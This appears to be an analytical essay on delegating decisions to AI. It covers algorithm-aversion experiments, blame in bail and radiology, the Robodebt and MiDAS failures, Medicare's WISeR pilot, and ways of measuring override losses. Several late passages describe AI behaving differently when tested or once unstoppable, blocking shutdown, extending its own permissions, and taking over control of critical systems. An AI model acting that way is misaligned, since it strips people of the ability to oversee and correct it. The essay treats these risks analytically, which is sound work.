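The experiment had no human advisers, so it cannot show whether people would have delegated more readily to a person. Other economists have found that people also pay to avoid handing decisions to other people, which suggests that much of this reluctance has nothing to do with AI. The reluctance isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who gives up £2.50 of her own money for the pleasure of choosing may be getting good value, but when a hospital manager keeps decisions for the same reason, the patients' health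 suffers.

People may be willing to use an algorithm if they keep a little control over its output. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict school students' results on a maths test. They told participants that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

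The researchers then varied the limit in an online experiment with 816 people:

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Changes of 2 percentiles cannot correct an average miss of 17.5, so these participants probably valued having a say more than fixing errors. They also predicted more accurately than people who could not change the model, because more of them used it. On the airline task, some people could instead replace 10 of the model's 20 predictions outright. The model was just as popular with them, but they predicted no more accurately than people who could change nothing.

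This remedy can work for quantities, such as a sales forecast that a manager may move by 2%, but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a defendant on bail. It also puts a person back into every decision. If the refund company paid staff $15 a claim to make harmless adjustments to the amounts, it would spend $150,000 a year to keep them content. It might do better to involve them in setting the AI's rules.

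### Mistaken beliefs about accuracy

People also withhold authority because they misjudge the system's ability or their own. In one of the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues made the bonus easier to earn by paying for any prediction within 20 percentiles. Participants became more confident in themselves but not in the model, and fewer chose the model. In a fact-checking experiment, people were also overconfident in their own information.

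Some beliefs are reasonable but out of date. Participants in the 2015 study thought a person was better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That is true when the model is a fixed formula, but not when its developer retrains it every few months.

The obvious remedy is to show people the record, but how an organisation does so seems to matter. Dietvorst and colleagues gave feedback one student at a time, so participants saw a string of misses and had to work out for themselves who was more accurate. Even a summary can mislead if it covers only one side. On the airline task, 66% of Logg's participants preferred the algorithm to themselves without knowing its record. In the 2018 follow-up, the researchers told people that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, and only 47% of those who could not change its predictions chose it. The comparison is loose because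 the experiments differed in other ways, including how they paid people. But an average error of 4.3 ranks sounds poor to someone who doesn't know that people working alone miss by more than 8, so a company that publishes its AI's error rate should publish its staff's error rate with it.

### Blame

Better information will not help much if a person expects to suffer for following it. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* models delegation to other people and points out that someone who hands over a decision can lose control but can also be relieved of responsibility. Whether they are relieved or blamed depends on who has to answer for a bad result.

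Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied how judges in Kentucky set bail. Judges heard about each arrested person over the phone and decided within minutes whether that person had to post money to leave jail. An algorithm already rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation against requiring money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The ratings stayed the same, so if judges cared only about the information in them, the recommendation should have changed little.

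Albright compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk cases, and by about 40% among those just below the high-risk line. But the law also required judges to consider the ratings, and Albright estimates that they had already done so in about 80% of cases before it took effect. After allowing for this, she attributes a 30% to 40% rise near the line to the recommendation alone. The recommendation also had an effect where judges can have learned almost nothing from the rating. Among people facing minor charges with no risk factors, the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

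Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame if a defendant reoffended. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending if released, and the judge rates the resulting blame at 10 on some scale. Leniency then has an expected downside of 2 for the judge. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge rates that outcome at 3, the expected downside is 1.5, so the judge demands money. Now suppose that a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, so the 10 falls to 6 while the judge's estimate of the risk stays at 20%. The expected downside of leniency falls to 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant without demanding money.

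The court data do not measure blame, so this is an interpretation. Judges may simply have felt they ought to do what the legislature wanted. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a couple of words were enough. The rise in leniency shows that a recommendation can change decisions a good deal, but not that the decisions got better.

People can also be blamed for departing from a recommendation. Albright mentions that after someone released on low bail killed a person, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the official risk assessment. Doctors have similar worries, and a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI* suggests that they are right to. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers presented more than 1,300 people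 acting as jurors with malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed something serious on a scan.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and 78.7% did when the radiologist missed a lung cancer. Jurors were less harsh when the AI had missed the problem too, or when they learned how often the AI was wrong. The cases were hypothetical, and real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Still, the study gives radiologists a reason to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even when they are confident that it is a false alarm.

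Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told Brown University that missing something the AI had caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. Fear of blame can therefore lead doctors to follow an AI too readily once it is installed, but it might also lead a cautious hospital not to buy a system that would catch more cancers.

This fear may be well founded, so training and a better display of accuracy would not remove it. The remedy has to change who is liable for a mistake. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients, and to require AI companies to carry enough insurance. A law that protected only doctors who follow the AI would give them another reason to agree with it. The law would also need to cover well-documented disagreement, but not all disagreement, since Angelova, Dobbie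 and Yang (2022) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Courts could also tell jurors the AI's error rate, which would take very little effort.

### When caution is justified

The researchers in most of these experiments knew that the algorithm was better, and often told participants that experts had built it. A real buyer usually has only the vendor's claim that a system is better. Refusing to hand decisions to a system is not algorithm aversion if nobody has yet shown that the system performs better. The same goes for decisions that depend on personal taste. Logg and colleagues note that it may be reasonable to trust a close friend over an algorithm about which film you would enjoy.

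Suppose a vendor tells the refund company that its AI gets 4% of claims wrong. The company's claims are unusual, so the manager thinks the AI is equally likely to get 20% of them wrong. The AI would cost either $20 or $100 per claim, an average of $60, while her staff cost $50 per claim. She is right to keep the staff, even if the vendor's figure later proves correct.

But she can find out with a small test. If she runs the AI on 100 old claims and has someone check the answers, she should see about 4 errors if the vendor is right and about 20 if not, and those results would be hard to confuse. Once she has seen 4 errors, or has decided not to run the test, her doubts about the AI's accuracy no longer justify keeping every claim with the staff.

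### Which remedies work

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. Changes to the setting in which people use an algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues think two approaches are especially worth testing further: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

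An effect of 0.23 is about as large as the average aversion among consumers, but one figure cannot be subtracted from the other because they come from different experiments with different people. These figures also measure how favourably people respond to algorithms, whereas an organisation wants a favourable response only to good ones. For adjustable predictions, Dietvorst and colleagues also measured accuracy, and found that people who could make small changes predicted more accurately. Telling staff that thousands of others found a system useful would probably make them more willing to use it whether or not it was good.

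## What is lost when an AI system gets too much authority?

Sometimes people are right to distrust a system. In the 2010s, Australia and the US state of Michigan each let software decide that large numbers of people had taken welfare money they were not owed, often without an official checking the case. Both governments later returned much of the money they had collected. The software applied fixed rules and was far simpler than current AI systems, but these are among the best-documented cases of giving software too much authority.

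### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit every fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. But the tax office only has records of earnings over a longer period, usually a year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records to look for overpayments going back to 2010. When people could not produce old payslips, the department often spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights in that period. This is called income averaging, and the scheme that relied on it became known as Robodebt.

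Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of A$500, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), she appears entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The department sends her a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

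Averaging income works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people who need unemployment benefit seldom do. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme. In the preface to the commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Most of the settlement was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

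None of these figures shows how often the department's staff had raised wrong debts before 2015, so the totals cannot be used to work out how much worse the automated scheme was than the process it replaced. The inquiry did not need a staff error rate, because it was examining whether the scheme was lawful and how it had come about.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system looked for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), it flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and an early review found that 93% of the findings it checked were wrong. People still quote that figure, but the full review, which the state finished in August 2017, found a lower error rate (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

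| How the agency reached its original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings and set out to refund more than $20.8 million. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS could detect a mismatch between two records, which is weak evidence of intent, but the state treated the mismatch as fraud and added penalties.

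The 44% doesn't reliably show how well people did the same job, because the software had started those cases too, and the agency may have sent investigators the harder ones or the easier ones. The agency also reports that judges changed 41% of its appealed decisions in the year to September 2016, after staff had taken over the fraud findings. But that figure covers every kind of decision, and people mostly appeal when they think they can win. To compare MiDAS with the staff it replaced, Michigan would have had to give both the same sample of claims, including some that nobody had flagged. The review covered only accusations, so it could not count the fraud that either side missed.

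The missing comparison with staff hardly changes the conclusion about MiDAS. Judged on false accusations alone, the software would have been the better choice only if staff were wrong in more than 85% of their fraud findings. When a system's error rate is less extreme, the choice depends on how often staff are wrong.

### The Medicare pilot

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, has traditionally paid for most treatments without asking doctors to get permission first. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states, where doctors now need advance approval for 13 services, including spinal injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to help assess the requests.

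Officially, the AI has little authority to refuse anyone, because a clinician must review every denial. The head of one contractor said in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* that its computers could approve requests but never deny them. But a clinician may approve the AI's suggestion without much checking, and the companies have a financial reason to tolerate this. According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a company can earn payment for a denial as long as nobody overturns it on resubmission or appeal. CMS can pay companies less if they perform badly, but EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%.

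Those records show that two companies turned down more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, denied more requests than it approved. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published by the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, describes a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which hospitals said that denials often did not fit the clinical criteria. One patient, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, was denied an injection, appealed, and got it approved more than seven weeks after the first application.

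A reader might discount the survey because Cantwell opposes the pilot and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay. In April a CMS spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the agency had no evidence of inappropriate denials and would act against companies that broke the rules. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called waits of several weeks unacceptable but said that Medicare had been "ripped off" by lucrative procedures that do patients no good. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) cites an official estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. Paying for a useless operation is also an error, and Medicare presumably made many such errors under the old arrangement.

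Denial rates alone cannot settle the argument. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas about 62% of requests are approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Private Medicare plans fully or partly approve more than 92%. But Medicare's regular contractors, who already vet a short list of hospital procedures, approved just under 75% of 207,000 requests in 2023, according to PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?*. An audit found that those contractors had handled 99% of requests correctly. When they lost an appeal, it was almost always because the doctor had sent more documents, so the mailman's eventual approval does not prove that the first decision was unreasonable given the documents then on file.

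The delays are much better documented than wrongful denials. Hospitals in the Washington survey said that procedures which used to take two weeks now took four to eight. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval. Much of the delay seems to come from a rushed launch, not from the AI's judgement. The Arizona contractor had sent out no decision letters by late February. The Ohio contractor warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

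Checking a random sample of approvals and denials against Medicare's coverage rules would show how often each company is wrong. CMS has promised audits, according to a question-and-answer sheet published by Warren County, New Jersey. Unlike Australia and Michigan, CMS already has the regular contractors' 99% to compare the results with. Until it publishes that comparison, the evidence supports the complaint about delay, but the complaint about wrongful denials remains plausible but unproven.

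### The same mistake in every case

Software can repeat one mistake in case after case. In a May 2017 update, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) explained why it had reversed 6,872 fraud findings. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Australia independently made almost the same mistake. Investigators apparently did not protect people from it. The reversal rate in the update was 47.5%, close to the final rate for cases that investigators had handled, so they had probably handled many of these cases too.

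Repeated errors change the spread of outcomes even when they leave the average alone. If the refund company's AI gets 4% of 10,000 claims wrong and the errors are unrelated, the yearly total will nearly always fall between 360 and 440. If the errors instead come from a single faulty rule that has a 4% chance of being triggered each year, the company will have no errors in most years and 10,000 in one year out of 25. The average is 400 in both cases. In general, for *N* claims, an error rate *e*, and a correlation *r* between the errors in any two claims, the standard deviation of the total is

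√[N e (1 − e)(1 + (N − 1) r)]

This is about 20 when *r* is zero and about 197 when *r* is only 0.01, so a bad year could bring 800 errors instead of 440.

The company has to consider the spread of errors as well as the average, because errors don't all cost the same $500. Making 10,000 mistakes in one year costs more than 25 times as much as making 400, because the complaints arrive together and staff cannot keep up. A customer wronged by one clerk can also ask for another, but asking again may not help a customer wronged by a rule, because the second decision may apply the same rule.

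A programmer can sometimes fix a faulty rule in an afternoon, much faster than a manager could retrain 50 careless clerks. The loss from a repeated error therefore depends heavily on how long the organisation takes to notice and act. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) says that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and continued until November 2019. Tribunals had also ruled against averaging many times in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. If the department raised debts at a steady pace, about two-thirds of the A$1.73 billion came after 2016. The true share is probably higher, because the scheme started as a pilot. Ministers and officials could have prevented most of the damage by acting on complaints, although it would have taken better software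 to prevent the original mistake.

### Errors that spread

A wrong figure also does harm when the government acts on it. In Australia, the government used averaged incomes to calculate debts, which it could then take out of later tax refunds. In Michigan, a fraud finding brought penalties and interest. Michigan Public reports that the state fund holding this money grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, though not all of that came from false accusations.

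AI agents face the same problem within a single task, because each step relies on earlier ones. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power 50). If later steps repair half of the mistakes, the agent will finish with no unrepaired mistakes 78% of the time. A company that tests the steps separately would measure 99% reliability and might give the agent far more authority than is justified. Some steps also do damage that a later check cannot repair, as when a coding agent deletes files.

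Srivastava and Sah suggest judging an organisation's exposure by scoring its AI system on who makes the decision, how hard the decision is to override, and how slowly people notice a failure. The highest score becomes the system's level of automation, so adding a human reviewer does little if nobody can reverse a decision quickly. The Medicare pilot would get a middling score for who decides, because a clinician reviews denials, but a higher one for overriding if a patient has to wait weeks for an appeal. Taking the highest score is a convention that they say others should test against real incidents, but it at least discourages organisations from citing their reviewers as proof of safety.

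### Lost skill

People who hand over a task get less practice at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

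Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out.

The study was not a randomised trial of deskilling, though, so other changes may explain the result. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so the effect may be temporary, or may reflect attention more than skill.

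A hospital could still be right to use the system even if the AI caused the whole drop. Suppose the AI raises detection by 6 points when it is on, and its use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Average detection then rises as long as the AI is on for more than half of all examinations. If it is on for 90% of them, the average gain is 4.8 points. The loss falls mainly on patients examined when the system is down, and the hospital could reduce it by having doctors occasionally work without the AI.

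Deskilling also distorts later comparisons between staff and the AI. If the refund company's staff get 7% of claims wrong today and 12% wrong after five years of watching the AI, the AI will look better every year even if it doesn't improve. To measure its gains, the company should keep the original 7% as the baseline. It should also include retraining in the cost of ever returning the work to staff.

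### How many clean runs are enough?

The losses described so far left records that people could count. A rare disaster usually leaves no record until it happens, so until then a company has only a string of successes to go on. The rule given earlier for clean audits applies here too. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no failures. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

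Suppose a failure costs $1 million and each run that the AI completes alone saves $20. The company breaks even at one failure in 50,000 runs. To bring the upper limit down to that level, it needs 3 × 50,000, or 150,000, clean runs. Any failure along the way raises the number:

| Serious failures seen | 95% upper limit | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 150,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 237,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 315,000 |

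If a person checks every run while the company gathers this evidence, the company gives up the $20 saving 150,000 times. That costs $3 million, three times as much as the disaster it is worried about. The ratio is the same for any loss and any saving, because the number of runs needed is three times the loss divided by the saving. Testing on this scale is worth the money only if the company expects to use the AI for a great many runs afterwards.

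A company that only wants the lowest expected loss could stop testing sooner, because the 95% confidence level is a convention and an upper limit is a pessimistic estimate. If the company starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate of the rate after *n* clean runs is 1/(n + 2), which falls to the break-even point after about 50,000 runs. Few people would start from that assumption, since it implies a 50% chance that the first run will fail.

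The company usually has some evidence before it starts. For example, an earlier version of the AI may have completed 200,000 clean runs, and engineers may judge that each is worth a quarter of a new one. Those runs then count as 50,000, which leaves 100,000 to go. The quarter is a guess, and if the new version works quite differently, the right figure may be close to zero. A cut-off like the one considered for the refund company may help more than this earlier evidence. If it caps the damage at $100,000, the company needs 15,000 runs instead of 150,000.

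Staged tests can reduce the number of runs needed even further. If a disaster is possible only when two customers' records get mixed up, which happens once in 1,000 runs, the company can mix them up on purpose. After 150 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate in that situation is 2%. Since the situation arises once in 1,000 runs, the overall limit is one in 50,000, the same limit that 150,000 clean ordinary runs would give. This reasoning fails if an unforeseen situation can also cause the disaster, or if the AI behaves differently in a test. Recent models often identify a situation as a possible test, which makes any error rate measured this way less reliable.

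### Losses that nobody can undo

Australia could refund the debts it had wrongly collected, but it could not undo the harm to families. Mothers told the royal commission that their children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and money paid to those families can only compensate them. Most decisions about AI authority involve some harm that cannot be undone, and organisations already put a price on such harm when they decide how much to spend on road barriers or hospital staff.

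Losing control of a very capable AI would be different, because it would also leave people unable to correct other mistakes. A government might let such a system run its power grid, its armed forces and the computers the system itself runs on. If the AI then pursued aims the government did not intend, and was better than officials at planning and persuasion, they might be unable to take the authority back. The government could also lose control without any conflict, if officials handed over one task after another, each for a good reason, until nobody remembered how to do the work and switching the system off would cause a catastrophe.

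An AI's record of safe operation is weak evidence that it will stay safe with authority humans can't take back. It may behave well with limited authority but differently once nobody can stop it. Nobody can collect data on a failure that ends human control, as a company can with failed refunds. Weighing such a loss against the benefits of autonomy is also hard. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero rules out granting the authority, however large the benefit. If the loss is enormous but finite, the decision depends on whether its chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and there is no agreed method for telling which it is.

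In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

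Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The three men's public statements overlap more than the headlines implied. All three help run competing companies, so each has commercial reasons to sound responsible.

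This dispute reflects an older disagreement about whether large enough benefits could justify any grant of authority. Some people think certain powers should never be granted, whatever the estimates of harm show. They can point out that those who make the estimates often profit from low ones, and that a firm rule is harder to argue away than an estimate. Others object for reasons unrelated to risk. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone who knows better has the right to rule. If he is right, an AI that made better laws than any parliament would still lack the authority to make them, however low its error rate.

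Someone who prefers to weigh every loss can reply that refusing to give an AI authority may also cause irreversible losses, such as when a patient dies because no AI was allowed to diagnose her. A ban may also stop anyone from counting these losses.

The harm a ban would do depends largely on how wide it is. A rule that no AI may make life-critical decisions would cover the eye-screening system, and some people would lose their sight as a result. A rule that no AI may extend its own permissions or block an attempt to switch it off would barely affect the clinic, since neither power helps to find damaged retinas.

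## How can the loss be measured when only one decision is ever seen?

Few organisations ban AI from serious decisions or let it make them alone. Most let the AI recommend something and allow staff to override it. If staff override good recommendations, the organisation loses part of what the AI could have gained for it:

loss from overrides = number of cases × share overridden × accuracy gap × cost of an error

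The accuracy gap is the staff's error rate on the overridden cases minus the error rate the AI would have had on them. When staff mostly catch the AI's mistakes, the gap is negative and the overrides save money.

Suppose the refund company's AI makes a recommendation on all 10,000 claims and staff override 500 of them (5%). An auditor finds that the AI was right about 350 of the 500 and wrong about 150. Each claim is a yes-or-no decision, so the staff were wrong about the 350 and right about the 150. The AI was right on 70% of the overridden claims and the staff on 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points, so the overrides cost 10,000 × 5% × 40% × $500 = $100,000 a year. If the AI had instead been wrong about 300 of the 500, the overrides would have saved $50,000.

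The company can do this sum because it can audit old claims. For many decisions, no audit can find the right answer.

### Selective labels

When a judge releases a defendant before trial, court records later show whether he came back and whether police arrested him again. If she jails him, nobody learns what he would have done. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Outcomes are seen only when the decision-maker chooses one of the options. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down, and so does Medicare with patients who never get the injection. Fact-checkers don't have this problem, because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on what the checker decides.

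Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants. Judges jailed 12% of those people anyway, or about 10 in every 100 defendants overall. They also released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining, or about 9 in every 100. So roughly half of the overrides left no outcome to check, because the defendant was jailed.

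Court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and assuming they would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score can misstate the loss. Suppose 100 defendants share a score. A judge releases 80 of them, and 8 (10%) miss court or commit a new crime. If the other 20 are just like them, 2 of the 20 would have done the same, and the judge jailed 18 people needlessly. But she may have jailed those 20 because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. If half of them would have offended, she prevented 10 offences and jailed 10 people needlessly.

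### Strict and lenient judges

Courts often assign a case to whichever judge is on duty, so different judges see similar mixes of defendants. Some judges are much stricter than others, and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used these differences in strictness to compare judges with an algorithm.

Suppose a lenient judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, while a strict judge sees a similar 1,000 and releases 800. From the lenient judge's 900, the algorithm jails the 100 it rates as riskiest, which leaves 800 released, the same number as the strict judge. If 70 of the algorithm's 800 offend and 90 of the strict judge's do, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to jail. This comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved, because the lenient judge actually released all 900 and their outcomes are on record.

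The comparison only tests an algorithm that chooses whom else to jail among the people a lenient judge released, because the 100 people whom the judge jailed stay in jail throughout. To simulate an algorithm that makes every decision, researchers have to estimate what some jailed defendants would have done if released. These estimates matter more the further the simulated policy departs from lenient judges' decisions.

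In one such simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A city has to choose one of these gains or take some of each. If it jails 250 of every 1,000 defendants, a 41.9% cut would mean about 105 fewer people in jail. Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. This is evidence against the idea that judges do worse on this measure because they care about something else, such as violence or racial fairness.

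These are upper estimates from a simulation in which the court always follows the algorithm's recommendation. In real courts, judges receive the recommendation but make the decision themselves, so the next step is to find out how they use it.

### The same release rate

A judge might override an algorithm because she wants to jail more or fewer people than it recommends, or because she disagrees with it about which people are dangerous. To test her judgement about people separately from her strictness, Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off until it released the same share of defendants as she did, then compared the two groups of released people.

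Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants:

| Risk score | Defendants | Would offend if released | Released by the judge | Released and offended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 200 | 10 | 180 | 9 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 170 | 17 |
| 3 | 200 | 30 | 160 | 24 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 | 150 | 30 |
| 5 (highest) | 200 | 60 | 140 | 42 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 800 | 122 |

The judge releases 800 people, of whom 122 offend (15.3%). To release the same number, the algorithm frees everyone with a score of 1 to 4, and 100 of them offend (12.5%). The judge's choices therefore lead to 22 more offences than the algorithm's. She also jails 22 more people who would not have offended, because she and the algorithm each jail 200 people and hers include 22 fewer who would have.

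A real court doesn't have the third column. In this example, it wouldn't know the outcomes of the 140 people with scores of 1 to 4 whom the judge jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimated such outcomes by comparing judges. Suppose that judges who release 80% of the people with scores of 1 to 4 see 11.5% of them offend, and judges who release 90% see 12% offend. If the pattern continues in a straight line, a judge who released all of them would see 12.5% offend, which is the figure needed to evaluate the algorithm. The researchers drew a line like this for each of many cut-offs.

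The city suited the method. It had 62 judges, whose release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, and the judge a defendant faced depended on the shift. Judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen at random whom to release. The 70% figure is rough, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%, but the 90% is firmer. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% and 10% figures in the final version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

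The 2.4 points are an average over everyone released, including people on whom the judge and the algorithm agreed. The figure therefore combines two terms of the override formula, the share of decisions overridden and the accuracy gap. The only missing term is the cost of an error. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year and save $2.8 million, or about $9,300 per offence.

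The researchers also priced the loss in another way. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% offended. By the researchers' estimate, the rate would have been lower, at 14.7%, if the city had released every defendant. That would have freed about 1,950 more people a year, and the researchers value their extra earnings and government benefits at $58 million.

If every defendant were released, the rate of misconduct would fall but the number of offences would rise. Judges released about 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those offended, whereas about 15 would offend if all 100 were released. Over some 11,000 cases a year, that is roughly 170 more offences. At $9,300 each, they would cost about $1.6 million, which is small compared with the $58 million. The choice between freedom and safety matters more, because the estimated loss is 20 times as large when the city takes the improvement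 as freedom. Anyone quoting a single figure for the cost of overrides should therefore also state which improvement it measures.

All of this assumes that the straight line continues up to 100%. To test that, the researchers stopped the line at the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The comparison also assumes that judges pursue the goal the law sets for them. A judge who cares mainly about preventing violence might look careless if the defendants she releases miss court dates, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each offence by its cost to society. They could not correct for arrests being an imperfect sign of crime.

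The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the score left out. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to troubling cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, charts release rates after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The weaker judges' release rate for other defendants dropped by about 12 percentage points within two work periods, while the better judges' rate barely moved.

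A court might therefore want to let only its best judges override. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. But Angelova and colleagues warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a reliable rating, even though the judges averaged about 600 cases each. A court would need several more years of records to choose which judges may override.

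### A randomised trial

The two studies so far assume that defendants are assigned to judges at random. A trial can guarantee a similar kind of randomness by design. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signed promise to return or demands cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores each person based on age and criminal history, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of 1,891 first-arrest cases, and the same judge decided the other half without it.

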